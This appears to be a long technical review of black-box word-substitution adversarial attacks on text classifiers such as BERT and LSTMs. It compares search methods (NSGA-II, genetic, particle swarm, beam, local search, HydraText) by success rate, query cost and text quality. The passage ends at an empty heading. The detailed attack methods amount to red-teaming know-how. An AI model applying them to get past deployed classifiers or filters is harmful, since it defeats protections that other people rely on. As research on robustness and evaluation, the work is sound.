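Because f₁ is an absolute change, it rewards raising the correct label's probability as well as lowering it. If the victim gives the correct label a probability of 0.60, a rewrite that raises this to 0.85 scores 0.25, while one that lowers it to 0.45, flipping the label, scores only 0.15. If the two are equal on overlap and similarity, the failed attack dominates the successful one. The problem is smaller when the victim is confident, since a probability of 0.98 has almost no room to rise. It matters most when the victim is unsure, on the texts that should be the easiest to attack. Using the fall in the correct label's probability, without the absolute value, would fix this.

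The original text scores the maximum of 1 on the other two objectives, so it is at the end of the front, where its crowding distance is normally infinite. If it enters the population, it will probably stay there.

This creates a problem for the final score, which doesn't include f₁ or any other test of whether the victim misclassifies the text. For example, an original text with an LM value of 5.5 scores 0.129, while a successful rewrite with an overlap of 0.82, a similarity of 0.95 and an LM value of 5.9 scores 0.093, so the attack would return the original. Mathai and colleagues mention no filter that removes failed attacks first, but their success rates would be hard to explain without one. If the attack did apply the final score to successful and failed texts alike, it must have discarded some of its successes, and the reported rates understate what the search found.

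None of the objectives measures grammar. GPT scores only the final population, so its scores can identify the most fluent remaining text but don't affect which texts survive earlier generations. The sequence-to-sequence model partly compensates, because it learned from ordinary sentences and tends to suggest words that fit. The 2018 attack, by comparison, uses a language model every time it changes a word. Adding perplexity as a fourth objective would require running GPT on every candidate in every generation and would worsen the problem with crowding distance.

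The final score also brings back the weights that dominance was supposed to make unnecessary. Taking logarithms turns the score into a weighted sum,

log f₂ + log f₃ − 1.2 × log LM

which sets a fixed exchange rate. A 10% loss of overlap, for instance, is worth accepting if LM falls by more than 8.4%. Mathai and colleagues don't explain why they chose 1.2. Still, something has to select a single text, and it is better to apply the weights after the search than during it. An attacker who prefers another exponent can rescore the saved population without sending any more queries. Chen and colleagues, who use NSGA-II to search for sequences of attacks, also need a separate formula to pick one compromise from the front.

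### The comparison with single-objective attacks

Liu and colleagues, who later developed a multi-objective attack called HydraText, judged the NSGA-II attack "significantly inferior" to existing single-objective attacks. They based this on the published results and did not run the attack themselves. Of the five datasets they used, only IMDB also appears in the study by Mathai and colleagues, and the two groups trained their classifiers separately.

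The closest match is a word-based LSTM on IMDB, with an accuracy of 89.8% in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 90.4% in the earlier ones.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II, swaps only | 23.6% | not reported |
| NSGA-II, swaps and typing errors | 42.7% | about 9% |
| PWWS | 70.5% | 6.5% |
| 2018 genetic attack | 82.4% | 10.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.7% | 5.6% |
| particle swarm | 99.9% | 4.5% |

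The 9% is an estimate based on the average overlap of 0.832 across the three IMDB classifiers. The lower four rows come from Liu and colleagues, who used reviews of 10 to 100 words and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of a review's words.

These differences in setup could change the numbers considerably, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 28 to 57 percentage points. The modification rates are stronger evidence against using several objectives. Making overlap an objective should at least have reduced the changes to the text, yet three of the four single-objective attacks changed a smaller share of the words.

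Even so, the comparison doesn't show that dominance is a bad way to choose texts. The attack also differs from the others in how it picks words, its strict similarity thresholds and the absolute value in f₁, and any of these could have lowered its success rate. Mathai and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of NSGA-II, which would have required running the same mutations and candidate sets with a single fitness number and the same query budget. Their results are therefore no evidence that the vector of objectives helped either.

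## Does the population earn its queries? Tests of search methods

An attack's success rate depends on its candidate sets, its constraints and its search method, and a new attack often differs from earlier ones in all three. Measuring what a population contributes therefore requires changing only the search method, as several studies have done.

### Fifteen comparisons with fixed candidates

Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack to compare greedy search, beam search, several word-ranking methods, the 2018 genetic algorithm and the particle swarm of Zang and colleagues. Each method searched for changes that raised the same score, 1 minus the probability of the correct label, and could change each word only once. The genetic algorithm and the swarm kept their original settings of 60 members and at most 20 rounds.

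The candidates came from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet or WordNet. Each replacement had to match the original word's part of speech and pass similarity thresholds of 0.9. Testing the three candidate sources against BERT on three datasets and an LSTM on two gave 15 comparisons. The table shows the three for BERT with WordNet candidates, with average queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
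|---|---|---|---|
| deletion ranking | 54.3% (238) | 54.0% (40) | 46.7% (30) |
| greedy | 63.2% (1,480) | 59.4% (69) | 49.6% (19) |
| beam, keeping eight texts | 67.3% (9,674) | 65.8% (303) | 52.6% (49) |
| genetic | 62.1% (8,257) | 65.6% (1,063) | 52.2% (250) |
| swarm | 74.9% (28,971) | 65.4% (2,078) | 51.9% (975) |

Across all 15 comparisons, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search in one, the same rate in two and a lower rate in twelve. It used more queries in eleven of the 15. Its true average query count is higher still, because the reported averages leave out failed attacks, which run for all 20 generations.

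Yoo and colleagues also conclude that the genetic algorithm often succeeds less than simple greedy methods. Compared with full greedy search, that is true only for long texts. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate in all nine comparisons on short texts, but a lower one in five of the six on Yelp's long texts. One would expect the opposite, since long texts give a more sophisticated search far more combinations to explore. A likely reason is that the genetic algorithm adds about one change per generation and stops after 20 generations, while greedy search continues until it runs out of words.

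The swarm beat beam search by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Almost all of that came from the long Yelp reviews, where its lead averaged 2.8 points, compared with about 0.1 on the short texts. So a population can be worth having on long reviews if the attacker is willing to send tens of thousands of queries.

Most attackers do care how many queries they use, so Yoo and colleagues also measured success under query limits of up to 20,000 per text for Yelp and 3,000 for MR and SNLI. On the two review datasets, word ranking did best with few queries. Greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose, and both population methods lagged behind. With very few queries, even random order beat deletion ranking, which needs one query per word before it changes anything. On SNLI, those initial queries weren't worthwhile.

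They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and word ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. For long texts where the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimization.

The population didn't produce better texts either. On the Yelp reviews where every search method fooled BERT using HowNet candidates, beam search changed 2.4% of the words, the genetic algorithm 4.2% and the swarm 6.1%. Similarity to the original fell in the same order. The genetic algorithm changed more words than plain greedy search in all 15 comparisons, but fewer than deletion ranking in 13 of them.

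### How much is there to search?

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, first tried to estimate gradients from queries alone, a technique that had worked well on images. Their attack tests several neighbours of a word, combines the measured effects into a direction in embedding space and moves to the nearest word in that direction. It did little better than existing searches, so they tested how well an attack could do with hardly any search.

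The simplest baselines go through the words once in random order and try one replacement for each. Depending on the baseline, the replacement is random, the closest allowed neighbour or the farthest one. Each try uses one query, and the change stays only if it improves the score. A "repeated random" version keeps going through the text, and can change the same word more than once, until the label flips or it reaches a limit.

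Berger and colleagues ran these attacks on BERT under three sets of rules. The strict rules resemble those of Yoo and colleagues, with similarity thresholds of 0.9. The relaxed rules lower the thresholds to 0.7. The third set has no constraints, so an attack can replace a word with any of its 50 nearest neighbours. The table below shows the results on MR, with the attacks without constraints in the last two columns.

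| Search | Success, strict | Success, relaxed | Success, no constraints | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random, one pass | 11.5% | 33.6% | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| farthest, one pass | 12.3% | 36.1% | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
| repeated random | 17.3% | 63.9% | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| random order, best replacement | 16.8% | 76.7% | 99.6% | 173 | 20.2% |
| deletion ranking | 17.0% | 78.8% | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
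| beam, keeping eight texts | 21.8% | 90.2% | 100.0% | 2,504 | 8.9% |
| genetic | 19.4% | not run | 99.6% | 2,579 | 10.3% |
| swarm | 22.0% | not run | 100.0% | 4,010 | 10.5% |

Under the strict rules there is almost nothing to search. The average word in the counter-fitted vocabulary has 0.72 neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.9, and words that have any neighbours average 2.63. That means only about 27% of words have one at all. If the words of a 20-word review were typical, five or six of them could change, which leaves roughly 600 to 2,300 versions of the text. Berger and colleagues report an average of 2,659 queries for the genetic attack here, enough to try every version. (Yoo and colleagues report 516 for the same combination, perhaps because of a difference in how the two studies count failed attacks.)

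Without constraints, nearly every attack succeeds, so the success rate can't separate a good search from a bad one, but the share of words replaced (last column) can. Repeated random sampling comes within a percentage point of the genetic algorithm's success rate with about 160 times fewer queries, but it replaces more than a third of the words, compared with a tenth for the genetic algorithm. Berger and colleagues conclude that search is not always necessary, which holds if the attacker only wants a wrong label. If the attacker also wants few changes, the genetic algorithm's extra queries help, though beam search does slightly better with slightly fewer queries.

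Success rates differ most under the relaxed rules, ranging from 33.6% to 90.2% among the methods in the table. Unfortunately, Berger and colleagues didn't test the genetic algorithm or the swarm under those rules.

The table also shows the effect of choosing words at random, because deletion ranking and "random order, best replacement" differ only in the order of the words. Random order lowers success by at most about two points, but without constraints it raises the share of changed words from 16.4% to 20.2%. Success drops far more on long texts with many candidates, as in the experiment on Yelp with HowNet, where it fell by about 20 points. These results come from searches that hold a single text and visit each word once, whereas a genetic algorithm draws positions many times and can recover from a bad draw.

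### Local search and its guarantee

A search can also reverse bad substitutions without a population. Liu and colleagues proposed a local search that keeps one text and can add a substitution, restore an original word, or exchange one substitution for another. It tests every such change, makes the one that raises the score most, and repeats until the label flips or no change helps. If it could only add substitutions, it would be ordinary greedy search.

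They ran it against the 2018 genetic algorithm with the same candidates, constraints and victim models, averaging ten runs of the genetic algorithm.

| Dataset and victim | Genetic: success | Genetic: queries | Local: success | Local: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 94.6% | 2,257 | 99.3% | 665 |
| SNLI, simple network | 33.8% | 2,989 | 42.8% | 128 |

Local search does better on both counts. The swarm's results were closer, within two percentage points of local search in all six comparisons and slightly ahead on IMDB against BERT (94.8% to 94.2%). Liu and colleagues write that local search cuts queries by an order of magnitude in six of the eight comparisons with population methods, but their figures support that only for the three on SNLI, where it cuts queries by a factor of 9 to 23. On film reviews the factor is 1.2 to 5.

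The two methods produced texts of similar quality. Local search changed slightly fewer words than the swarm in five of the six comparisons. Three volunteers judged 100 texts from each attack on SST-2 and found that 78% of local search's texts kept their original label, compared with 79% of the swarm's.

Liu and colleagues also proved a bound on how far local search can fall short. Let f be the score, S the set of substitutions it ends with, C the best possible set and V the set of all candidates. Then

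2f(S) + f(V∖S) ≥ f(C) + a correction

The correction is zero if the score has diminishing returns and can be negative otherwise. V∖S contains every substitution that the search did not choose. If any word has more than two candidates, V∖S puts at least two replacements in the same position. That isn't a possible text, so its score counts as zero. If the score also has diminishing returns, then f(S) ≥ f(C)/2, which means the search reaches at least half of the best possible score.

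This is the first such guarantee for word substitution in general, but it is little practical help to an attacker. Liu and colleagues tested the score on 300 texts and found diminishing returns in only one. The score also can't exceed 1, so half of the best score is at most 0.5. With two labels, the prediction flips only above 0.5, so even in the ideal case the guarantee doesn't ensure a successful attack. For one SST-2 sentence, Liu and colleagues calculated a bound close to 0.5, while the search itself came close to the best possible score. But calculating the bound required trying every version of the sentence, which makes a search unnecessary.

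Local search also shares the weakness of any search guided only by the victim's confidence. In the earlier example with words A, B and C, it would first replace A and then, say, B. It could then reach the better text, {B, C}, by exchanging A for C, but this lowers the probability of the correct label only to 0.48, while adding C lowers it to 0.38. So local search adds C and returns the same three substitutions as the greedy attack.

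### Successes that shouldn't count

All these success rates depend on the assumption that any text passing the constraints is a valid adversarial example. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most attacks fool the classifier, but often with unnatural language and without properly preserving the original label. Morris and colleagues measured how success rates change when the constraints match human judgement more closely.

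Morris et al. (2020) kept TextFooler's search method but made its constraints stricter. They asked people whether altered texts kept their meaning, and raised the similarity thresholds until the average answer was about "agree", or 4 out of 5. The resulting minimums were 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They also rejected any text in which LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found a new error.

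| Dataset | Success, original constraints | Success, strict constraints | Meaning, original | Meaning, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |

Removing the word threshold raised success on MR the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

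Strict constraints also reduced the benefit of using a population. On MR, the genetic search led deletion ranking by about four points under TextFooler's original constraints, but by only 1.4 points (12.0% to 10.6%) under the strict ones, where it needed 4,432 queries per text and deletion ranking needed 27. The two methods changed the same share of words, about 11%, and people rated their texts almost equally.

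The strict constraints probably remove some valid attacks, and they let through some invalid ones. Chiang and Lee later examined the strict attack and found that its replacements were often the wrong form of the same verb. A high word threshold favours such forms over true synonyms, so some of the lost attacks were probably good ones. The grammar check also misses most wrong verb forms. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news sentences, LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per sentence. One example from Morris and colleagues that passes the strict constraints changes "skip the film" to "skip the films". This nearly preserves the meaning, but it shows only a weakness to plurals, which is narrower than "synonym substitution" suggests.

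Sentence similarity is a weak filter too, at least at the thresholds most attacks use. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text with random common words, and the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Many attacks set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave nearly the same scores as replacing them with synonyms.

A thesaurus doesn't solve the problem either. In 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on AG News, Chiang and Lee found that only 20.2% of the 26,600 replacements were synonyms in the sense used in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". PWWS had a success rate of 57.25% in that experiment, and many of those successes must have depended on such replacements. A more thorough search of the same candidates finds more bad combinations as well as more good ones.

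### Equal budgets and several aims

These tests are arguably poorly suited to a method meant to balance several aims. Every search followed the victim model's confidence and stopped at the first flipped label, and the experimenters measured word changes and similarity only at the end. This objection has some force, because success rates can hide large differences in quality. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), for instance, faster ways of selecting words needed at most a quarter of the queries that two older attacks needed, but changed two to four times as many words.

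It doesn't justify the 2018 genetic algorithm, which also lost to beam search on quality. But it leaves open how a population selected by Pareto dominance would perform, since Yoo, Berger, Liu, Morris and their colleagues all tested populations scored by a single fitness number.

Label-only attacks provide a more direct test of quality. They usually start from a heavily altered text that already fools the victim, then use their queries to bring it closer to the original. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, gave five such attacks the same starting procedure and the same number of queries, so all five had the same success rate and could differ only in the quality of their final texts. One of them, HLBB, evolves a population towards higher similarity.

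Guo and colleagues' own attack, LBA, keeps a single text. It picks one of the changed positions at random and tries a random synonym there. It then scores the new text on similarity, words changed, grammar and perplexity, using fixed weights. It also favours positions where earlier changes have flipped the label. The higher the combined score relative to the current text's, the more likely LBA is to accept the new text, and it queries the victim only about texts it accepts. TextHoaxer also refines a single text. The table gives the share of words changed in attacks on BERT.

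| Attack | MR, 50 queries | MR, 150 queries | IMDB, 400 queries | IMDB, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB (genetic) | 31.0% | 24.1% | 22.9% | 18.8% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 15.8% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| LBA | 14.0% | 12.1% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

LBA has an advantage in this comparison because its score includes the measures that Guo and colleagues report. But HLBB also did worse on similarity, the one quality it tries to maximise. On MR with 50 queries, its texts averaged 0.72 and LBA's 0.85. Against BERT, HLBB had the lowest similarity of the five attacks in all twelve combinations of dataset and budget. On IMDB with 700 queries, human readers gave HLBB's texts the original label 64.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for LBA's.

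LBA's success suggests that HLBB's weakness doesn't come from choosing words at random. A population uses many queries when every member needs its own, and 50 queries wouldn't cover one generation of 60. LBA also rejects bad texts before using queries on them, which a genetic algorithm could do too.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight label-only attacks with 100 queries each, and here the success rates do differ. The paper's own attack starts from the original text, looks for a small group of words that keeps the prediction stable while other words change, and then replaces words from that group. Against BERT on MR, it succeeded on 47.5% of texts and HLBB on 36.6%. On the much longer Yelp reviews, the figures were 9.7% and 6.4%. HLBB was sometimes near the bottom of the eight, but it came second against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on SST-2, with 26.8% to PivotAttack's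 29.6%.

Liang and colleagues also replaced their chosen group of words with random ones and kept the rest of the attack the same. Against an LSTM, success fell from 50.6% to 46% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. Choosing the words well therefore raised success by three to five percentage points when the attack had only 100 queries.

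## HydraText: a search whose front holds at most one successful attack

All the population-based searches in those comparisons ranked candidates by a single number. HydraText (Liu et al., 2021; revised 2023) uses dominance instead. Like the NSGA-II attack, it treats making few changes and staying close in meaning as objectives alongside fooling the victim. But the set of texts it keeps can never contain more than one successful attack, so it needs no weights to pick one at the end.

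The attacker still wants a single text, not a range of trade-offs. The extra objectives help the search find it. This approach, known as multi-objectivization, turns a single-objective problem into one with several objectives, in the hope that the new version has fewer local optima. A text that fools the victim poorly can survive because it has few changes, and it may later lead to a better text.

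HydraText adapts GSEMO, a simple evolutionary algorithm for choosing a subset of items. *Maximizing Submodular or Monotone Approximately Submodular Functions by Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017) describes how GSEMO tries both to raise a score and to keep the subset small, although only the best subset's score matters. *Maximizing Submodular or Monotone Functions under Partition Matroid Constraints* (2020) applies it to items that come in groups, with a limit on how many items each group may supply, and cites evidence that it escapes local optima better than greedy search. A word-substitution attack has the same structure, since the items are candidate replacements and each word's candidates form a group that may supply at most one.

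### The three objectives

Let S be the set of substitutions in an altered text, |S| the number of substitutions, and p the probability that the victim gives to the correct label. HydraText maximises three objectives:

- f₁ measures how well the text fools the victim. In a score-based attack, f₁ = 1 if the label is wrong and f₁ = 1 − p otherwise. In a label-only attack, f₁ = ∞ if the label is wrong and f₁ = |S| otherwise.
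- f₂ = −|S|, which rewards few changes.
- f₃ is the cosine similarity between the Universal Sentence Encoder vectors of the original and altered texts.

In a targeted attack, only the target label counts as a success, and its probability replaces 1 − p.

Every successful text gets an f₁ of 1, whatever probability the victim model assigns to the wrong label. With two labels, for example, a successful text scores 1 whether the correct label's probability is 0.48 or 0.02. Once the label has flipped, another substitution can't improve f₁ and makes f₂ worse. The NSGA-II attack doesn't cap its score this way, so a text can get onto the front by pushing the victim model's output further after the label has flipped.

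The label-only form of f₁ rewards a failed text for having more changes, because the attacker cannot see the classifier's probabilities and more changes make a label flip more likely. Since f₂ penalises the same changes, two failed texts with different numbers of changes never dominate each other. The search can therefore keep a failed text for each number of changes while it looks for its first success.

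### Similarity only breaks ties

In HydraText, one text weakly dominates another if it is at least as good on both f₁ and f₂. It dominates the other if it is also strictly better on one of these, or if the two tie on both and it has the higher f₃. This differs from ordinary dominance over all three objectives because f₃ only breaks ties.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for demoting similarity. First, comparing texts on two objectives is simpler than comparing them on three. Second, in their greedy runs on four reviews, similarity fell steadily as the number of changes grew, so they expected a search for fewer changes to also find texts with higher similarity.

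That is true of one text that gains more and more substitutions, but it needn't be true of two texts with different substitutions. A successful text with two changes and a similarity of 0.70 dominates one with three changes and a similarity of 0.95, so HydraText discards the second. An attacker who would rather change one more word to stay closer to the original can't express that preference. HydraText needs no weights because it always ranks getting the wrong label first, the number of changes second, and similarity third.

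### Why at most one success survives

When HydraText creates a new text, it checks whether any text in the kept set dominates it. If none does, the new text enters and removes every member that it weakly dominates. As a result, no member of the kept set ever weakly dominates another. The limits on the set's size and on the number of successes follow in four steps:

1. Two texts with the same number of changes tie on f₂. The one with the higher f₁ weakly dominates the other, and if they tie on f₁ too, each weakly dominates the other. The kept set can therefore hold only one text for each number of changes.
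2. A text of n words can have anywhere from 0 to n changes, so the kept set has at most n + 1 members.
3. Two successful texts tie on f₁, so the one with fewer changes weakly dominates the other. If they have the same number of changes, step 1 applies. The kept set can therefore hold only one successful text.
4. A successful text has the highest possible f₁, so it weakly dominates every text with as many changes or more. All other members of the kept set must have fewer changes than the successful one.

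HydraText returns the member of its front with the highest f₁, which is the successful text if there is one. That text has the fewest changes of all the successes found, with ties broken by highest similarity.

This avoids two problems with the NSGA-II attack. The kept set can't exceed n + 1 members, so HydraText doesn't need crowding distance to thin it out, and it has no final formula that might rank the unaltered original above a successful attack.

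HydraText also selects the successful rewrite with the fewest changes in the earlier example, where no weighted sum could. The rewrites with three and four changes both flip the label, so both have an f₁ of 1, and the one with three changes dominates the other.

### A random search with three moves

The kept set starts with only the original text. In each generation, HydraText draws one member at random, with equal chances for all, and makes up to three new texts from it:

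- **Insertion** replaces a randomly chosen word that is still in its original form.
- **Deletion** restores a randomly chosen word that an earlier step replaced.
- **Exchange** removes one substitution and adds another, both at random.

It then queries the victim model on the new texts and updates the kept set. The search stops after 2,000 generations, which limits it to 6,000 queries. It can stop earlier if it has tried every text one move away from the best one. An archive stores the victim model's outputs, so the search queries a repeated text only once.

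HydraText has no crossover, so it is an evolutionary algorithm but not a genetic algorithm in the narrow sense. It doesn't rank words by gradient or by the effect of deleting them. It explores through random draws and exploits earlier results by taking all parents from the kept set. Liu and colleagues' local search uses the same three kinds of move but always takes the best one.

Once the search has a successful text with k changes, all other members of the kept set have fewer, so a new text has at most k changes unless it comes from an insertion into the successful text itself. That insertion produces k + 1 changes, and the result can never enter the kept set, so skipping it would save queries without losing any text the search would keep. A new successful text replaces the current one if it has fewer than k changes, or k changes and a higher similarity.

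Deletion soon removes substitutions that the attack doesn't need. Suppose the successful text has four changes, one of them unnecessary. The kept set then has at most five members, so the search has at least a 1/5 × 1/4, or 5%, chance of trying that deletion in each generation. The chance that it never tries it in 100 generations is at most 0.6%.

Restoring words also matters because some substitutions work against the attacker. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with BERT and the phrase "arguably the year's silliest movie".

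| Substitutions | f₁ |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0041 |
| arguably → probably | 0.0020 |
| silliest → weirdest | 0.0322 |
| both | 0.0044 |

If a text already contains both substitutions, restoring "arguably" makes f₁ seven times as high. Adding "weirdest" raises f₁ by 0.0281 in the original text but by only 0.0024 once "probably" is in place, so its return diminishes. Liu and colleagues also mistakenly present these numbers as a violation of diminishing returns. Their separate test of 300 texts is much better evidence that diminishing returns are rare.

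### The A-B-C example

In the earlier example with words A, B and C, greedy search starts with A and ends with {A, B, C}, although {B, C} is the better attack. The table shows one possible run of score-based HydraText and lists only the texts that enter the kept set.

| New text | How it arises | f₁ | Kept set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| {B} | insertion into the original | 0.25 | original, {B} |
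| {A} | insertion into the original | 0.30 | original, {A} |
| {A, B} | insertion into {A} | 0.35 | original, {A}, {A, B} |
| {A, B, C} | insertion into {A, B} | 1 | original, {A}, {A, B}, {A, B, C} |
| {B, C} | deletion of A from {A, B, C} | 1 | original, {A}, {B, C} |

HydraText initially makes the same mistake as greedy search, dropping {B} because {A} scores better with the same number of changes. But it keeps searching after the first flipped label, and removing A from {A, B, C} doesn't worsen f₁ because the label stays wrong. HydraText then drops both {A, B} and {A, B, C} in favor of {B, C}. No single substitution flips the label in this example, so {B, C} is the final answer.

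The front holds at most one successful attack only because f₁ gives every success the same value. If f₁ were always 1 − p, {A, B, C} would score 0.62 and {B, C} only 0.52. Neither would dominate the other, so both would stay on the front and the attacker would again have to choose.

An exchange can turn {A, B} directly into {B, C} by swapping A for C. The published pseudocode allows this, but the accompanying explanation describes an exchange only as a switch to a different synonym of the same word. The route through {A, B, C} is possible under both readings.

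The wider reading matters in a harder version of the example, with three more words that behave like A. If the search has found a success that replaces all four words, swapping one of them for B keeps the label wrong and the number of changes at four, but raises similarity from 0.52 to 0.62, so the new text wins the tie. Swapping another for C raises similarity to 0.72. Only the tie-breaker favours these two swaps. After them, the search can delete the two remaining A-like words one at a time and arrive at {B, C}.

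In the original example, a label-only version of HydraText can reach {B, C} more easily. The failed texts {A}, {B} and {C} tie on f₁ and f₂, so the search chooses among them by similarity, and {B} or {C} takes the place that {A} holds in the score-based attack. One more insertion can then produce {B, C} and flip the label. The attacker does better with less information here because the probabilities made A attractive.

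### Tests on 44,237 instances

Liu and colleagues tested HydraText on IMDB, MR, AG News, SNLI and MultiNLI, attacking three victim models on each dataset. MultiNLI has the same task as SNLI but takes its sentences from more varied sources, such as fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. Each of the 44,237 instances pairs a text with a victim model, so one text can count up to three times.

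The earlier limits of at most 100 words per text and 25% of words changed applied throughout. The length limit left only 2,132 of the roughly 22,700 IMDB reviews that BERT classified correctly. Every attack could use up to 6,000 queries per text. These are the results for BERT on IMDB.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic attack | 77.72% | 10.44% | 3,032 |
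| TextFooler | 99.25% | 5.81% | 221 |
| HydraText | 100% | 3.74% | 1,324 |

HydraText did better than the 2018 attack on all three measures. Compared with TextFooler, it changed about a third fewer words but used six times as many queries, and the difference in success was about 16 reviews. An attacker who pays for each query could reasonably prefer TextFooler.

Part of the reason HydraText changes fewer words must be that it keeps looking for smaller changes after it succeeds, while the score-based attacks it was compared with all stop at the first wrong label. A fairer comparison would let TextFooler use some of its leftover queries to restore words it didn't need to change. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, so their results can't separate the benefit of dominance from the benefit of reducing the changes after a success.

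Their way of counting also helps the randomised attacks a little. They ran each randomised attack three times per text and took the median result, so an attack counted as successful if at least two runs succeeded. An attack with a 90% chance of success in each run would count as successful 97% of the time. They ran TextFooler and PWWS only once per text.

### Different candidates for different rivals

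In the score-based tests, HydraText took its candidate substitutions from HowNet, as the particle swarm attack of Zang and colleagues does. TextFooler, PWWS and the 2018 attack used synonyms, so HydraText's lead over these three reflects its candidates as well as its search. The particle swarm attack is the better comparison for judging the search.

In the label-only tests, HydraText was compared only with GADe, a genetic attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, and both used synonyms. Comparing the two settings shows how much the candidates matter. These results are for targeted attacks on BERT with SNLI.

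| Attack | Victim's output | Candidates | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic attack | probabilities | synonyms | 37.4% | 12.3% | 0.489 | 376 |
| PWWS | probabilities | synonyms | 30.3% | 11.4% | 0.424 | 18 |
| TextFooler | probabilities | synonyms | 56.0% | 11.7% | 0.490 | 120 |
| swarm | probabilities | HowNet | 72.8% | 11.8% | 0.455 | 446 |
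| HydraText | probabilities | HowNet | 73.9% | 11.8% | 0.554 | 244 |
| GADe | label only | synonyms | 70.8% | 13.0% | 0.473 | 1,801 |
| HydraText | label only | synonyms | 82.6% | 11.7% | 0.571 | 2,681 |

HydraText succeeded more often when it saw only labels, although it had less information. The same happened with the other two victim models on SNLI. Larger candidate sets are the likely reason. According to *HQA-Attack* (2024), label-only attacks usually take 50 counter-fitted neighbours as candidates for each word, several times as many as HowNet supplies on average. More queries may also have helped.

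The comparison with the swarm is much closer. With the same source of candidates, HydraText's success rate was 1.1 percentage points higher, and both attacks changed 11.8% of the words. On such short sentences that is only one or two words, so HydraText could hardly have changed fewer. It did better on similarity, at 0.554 against 0.455. The tie-breaker probably explains much of this, because many successful texts tie when one or two changes are enough. HydraText also needed little more than half as many queries as the swarm.

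HydraText's success rate was about 11 to 12 points higher than GADe's for all three victim models. It also changed fewer words and had higher similarity, but it used between 1.5 and 2.5 times as many queries. GADe must find a successful text by random substitution before it can start improving it, and the attack fails if it finds none. HydraText can build up to a success from failed texts.

### Where HydraText does not lead

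In the untargeted score-based tests, HydraText had the highest success rate in nine of the 15 combinations of dataset and victim model, the swarm in four and TextFooler in two. Liu and colleagues report that HydraText changed the fewest words and had the highest similarity on all five datasets. HydraText optimises both of these measures, so they also compared grammar and fluency, which it does not optimise. The table shows the results for BERT on AG News.

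| Attack | Increase in grammar errors | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic attack | 4.41% | 355 |
| PWWS | 5.85% | 356 |
| TextFooler | 3.12% | 360 |
| swarm | 0.67% | 387 |
| HydraText | 0.54% | 219 |

The two attacks that used HowNet candidates caused far fewer grammar errors than the other three, so the candidates probably explain most of that difference. They can't explain the difference in perplexity, because the swarm attack used the same candidates and had the worst perplexity. HydraText seems to have kept its texts more fluent by making fewer or better-chosen changes, even though fluency isn't one of its objectives.

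This advantage was much smaller on SNLI, where HydraText's perplexity against BERT was 301, compared with 307 for PWWS. On MultiNLI, PWWS had lower perplexity than HydraText against all three victim models, and the swarm caused fewer grammar errors against all three. Liu and colleagues suggest adding fluency as another objective in future work, which might help. But unless fluency served only as another tie-breaker, the kept set could contain several successful texts, and the attacker would again have to choose among them.

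In the label-only tests, HydraText did better than GADe on both grammar and perplexity in all 15 combinations.

### Transfer and retraining

An attack transfers if its altered texts also fool a model that the attacker never queried. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving an LSTM the texts altered to fool BERT, and vice versa. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on texts from score-based HydraText.

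| Direction | IMDB | MR | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| from BERT to the LSTM | 15.49 | 21.00 | 7.11 |
| from the LSTM to BERT | 12.70 | 16.86 | 12.70 |

Liu and colleagues call this good transfer, but most texts that fooled one model didn't fool the other. They give no transfer figures for rival attacks, so it is hard to tell whether HydraText's attacks transfer better or worse than those. The identical results for IMDB and AG News in the second row may be a copying error, especially since the label-only results also repeat one figure, 9.07, for the same two datasets.

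The design gives some reason to expect weak transfer to other models. Because all successes have the same f₁, HydraText keeps a text that barely fools the victim over one that fools it by a wider margin with an extra change. In the A-B-C example, it returns {B, C}, which leaves the correct label at 48% probability, and discards {A, B, C}, which leaves it at 38%. Another model could easily assign the correct label to a text so close to the victim's decision boundary.

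For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues attacked BERT on 8% of the training texts, added the results to the training set and retrained the model. They then attacked the retrained model.

| Dataset | Training | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | standard | 100% | 3.74% | 0.851 |
| IMDB | with HydraText examples | 96.12% | 5.88% | 0.793 |
| MR | standard | 86.12% | 9.37% | 0.720 |
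| MR | with HydraText examples | 82.50% | 10.47% | 0.691 |

The success rate fell by less than four points on each dataset, so the retrained models remain very easy to fool. Zang and colleagues obtained about the same small gain with their own examples. Retraining had a larger effect on the altered texts, at least on IMDB, where HydraText had to change over 50% more words, an improvement that the success rate mostly doesn't capture.

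### What people made of the texts

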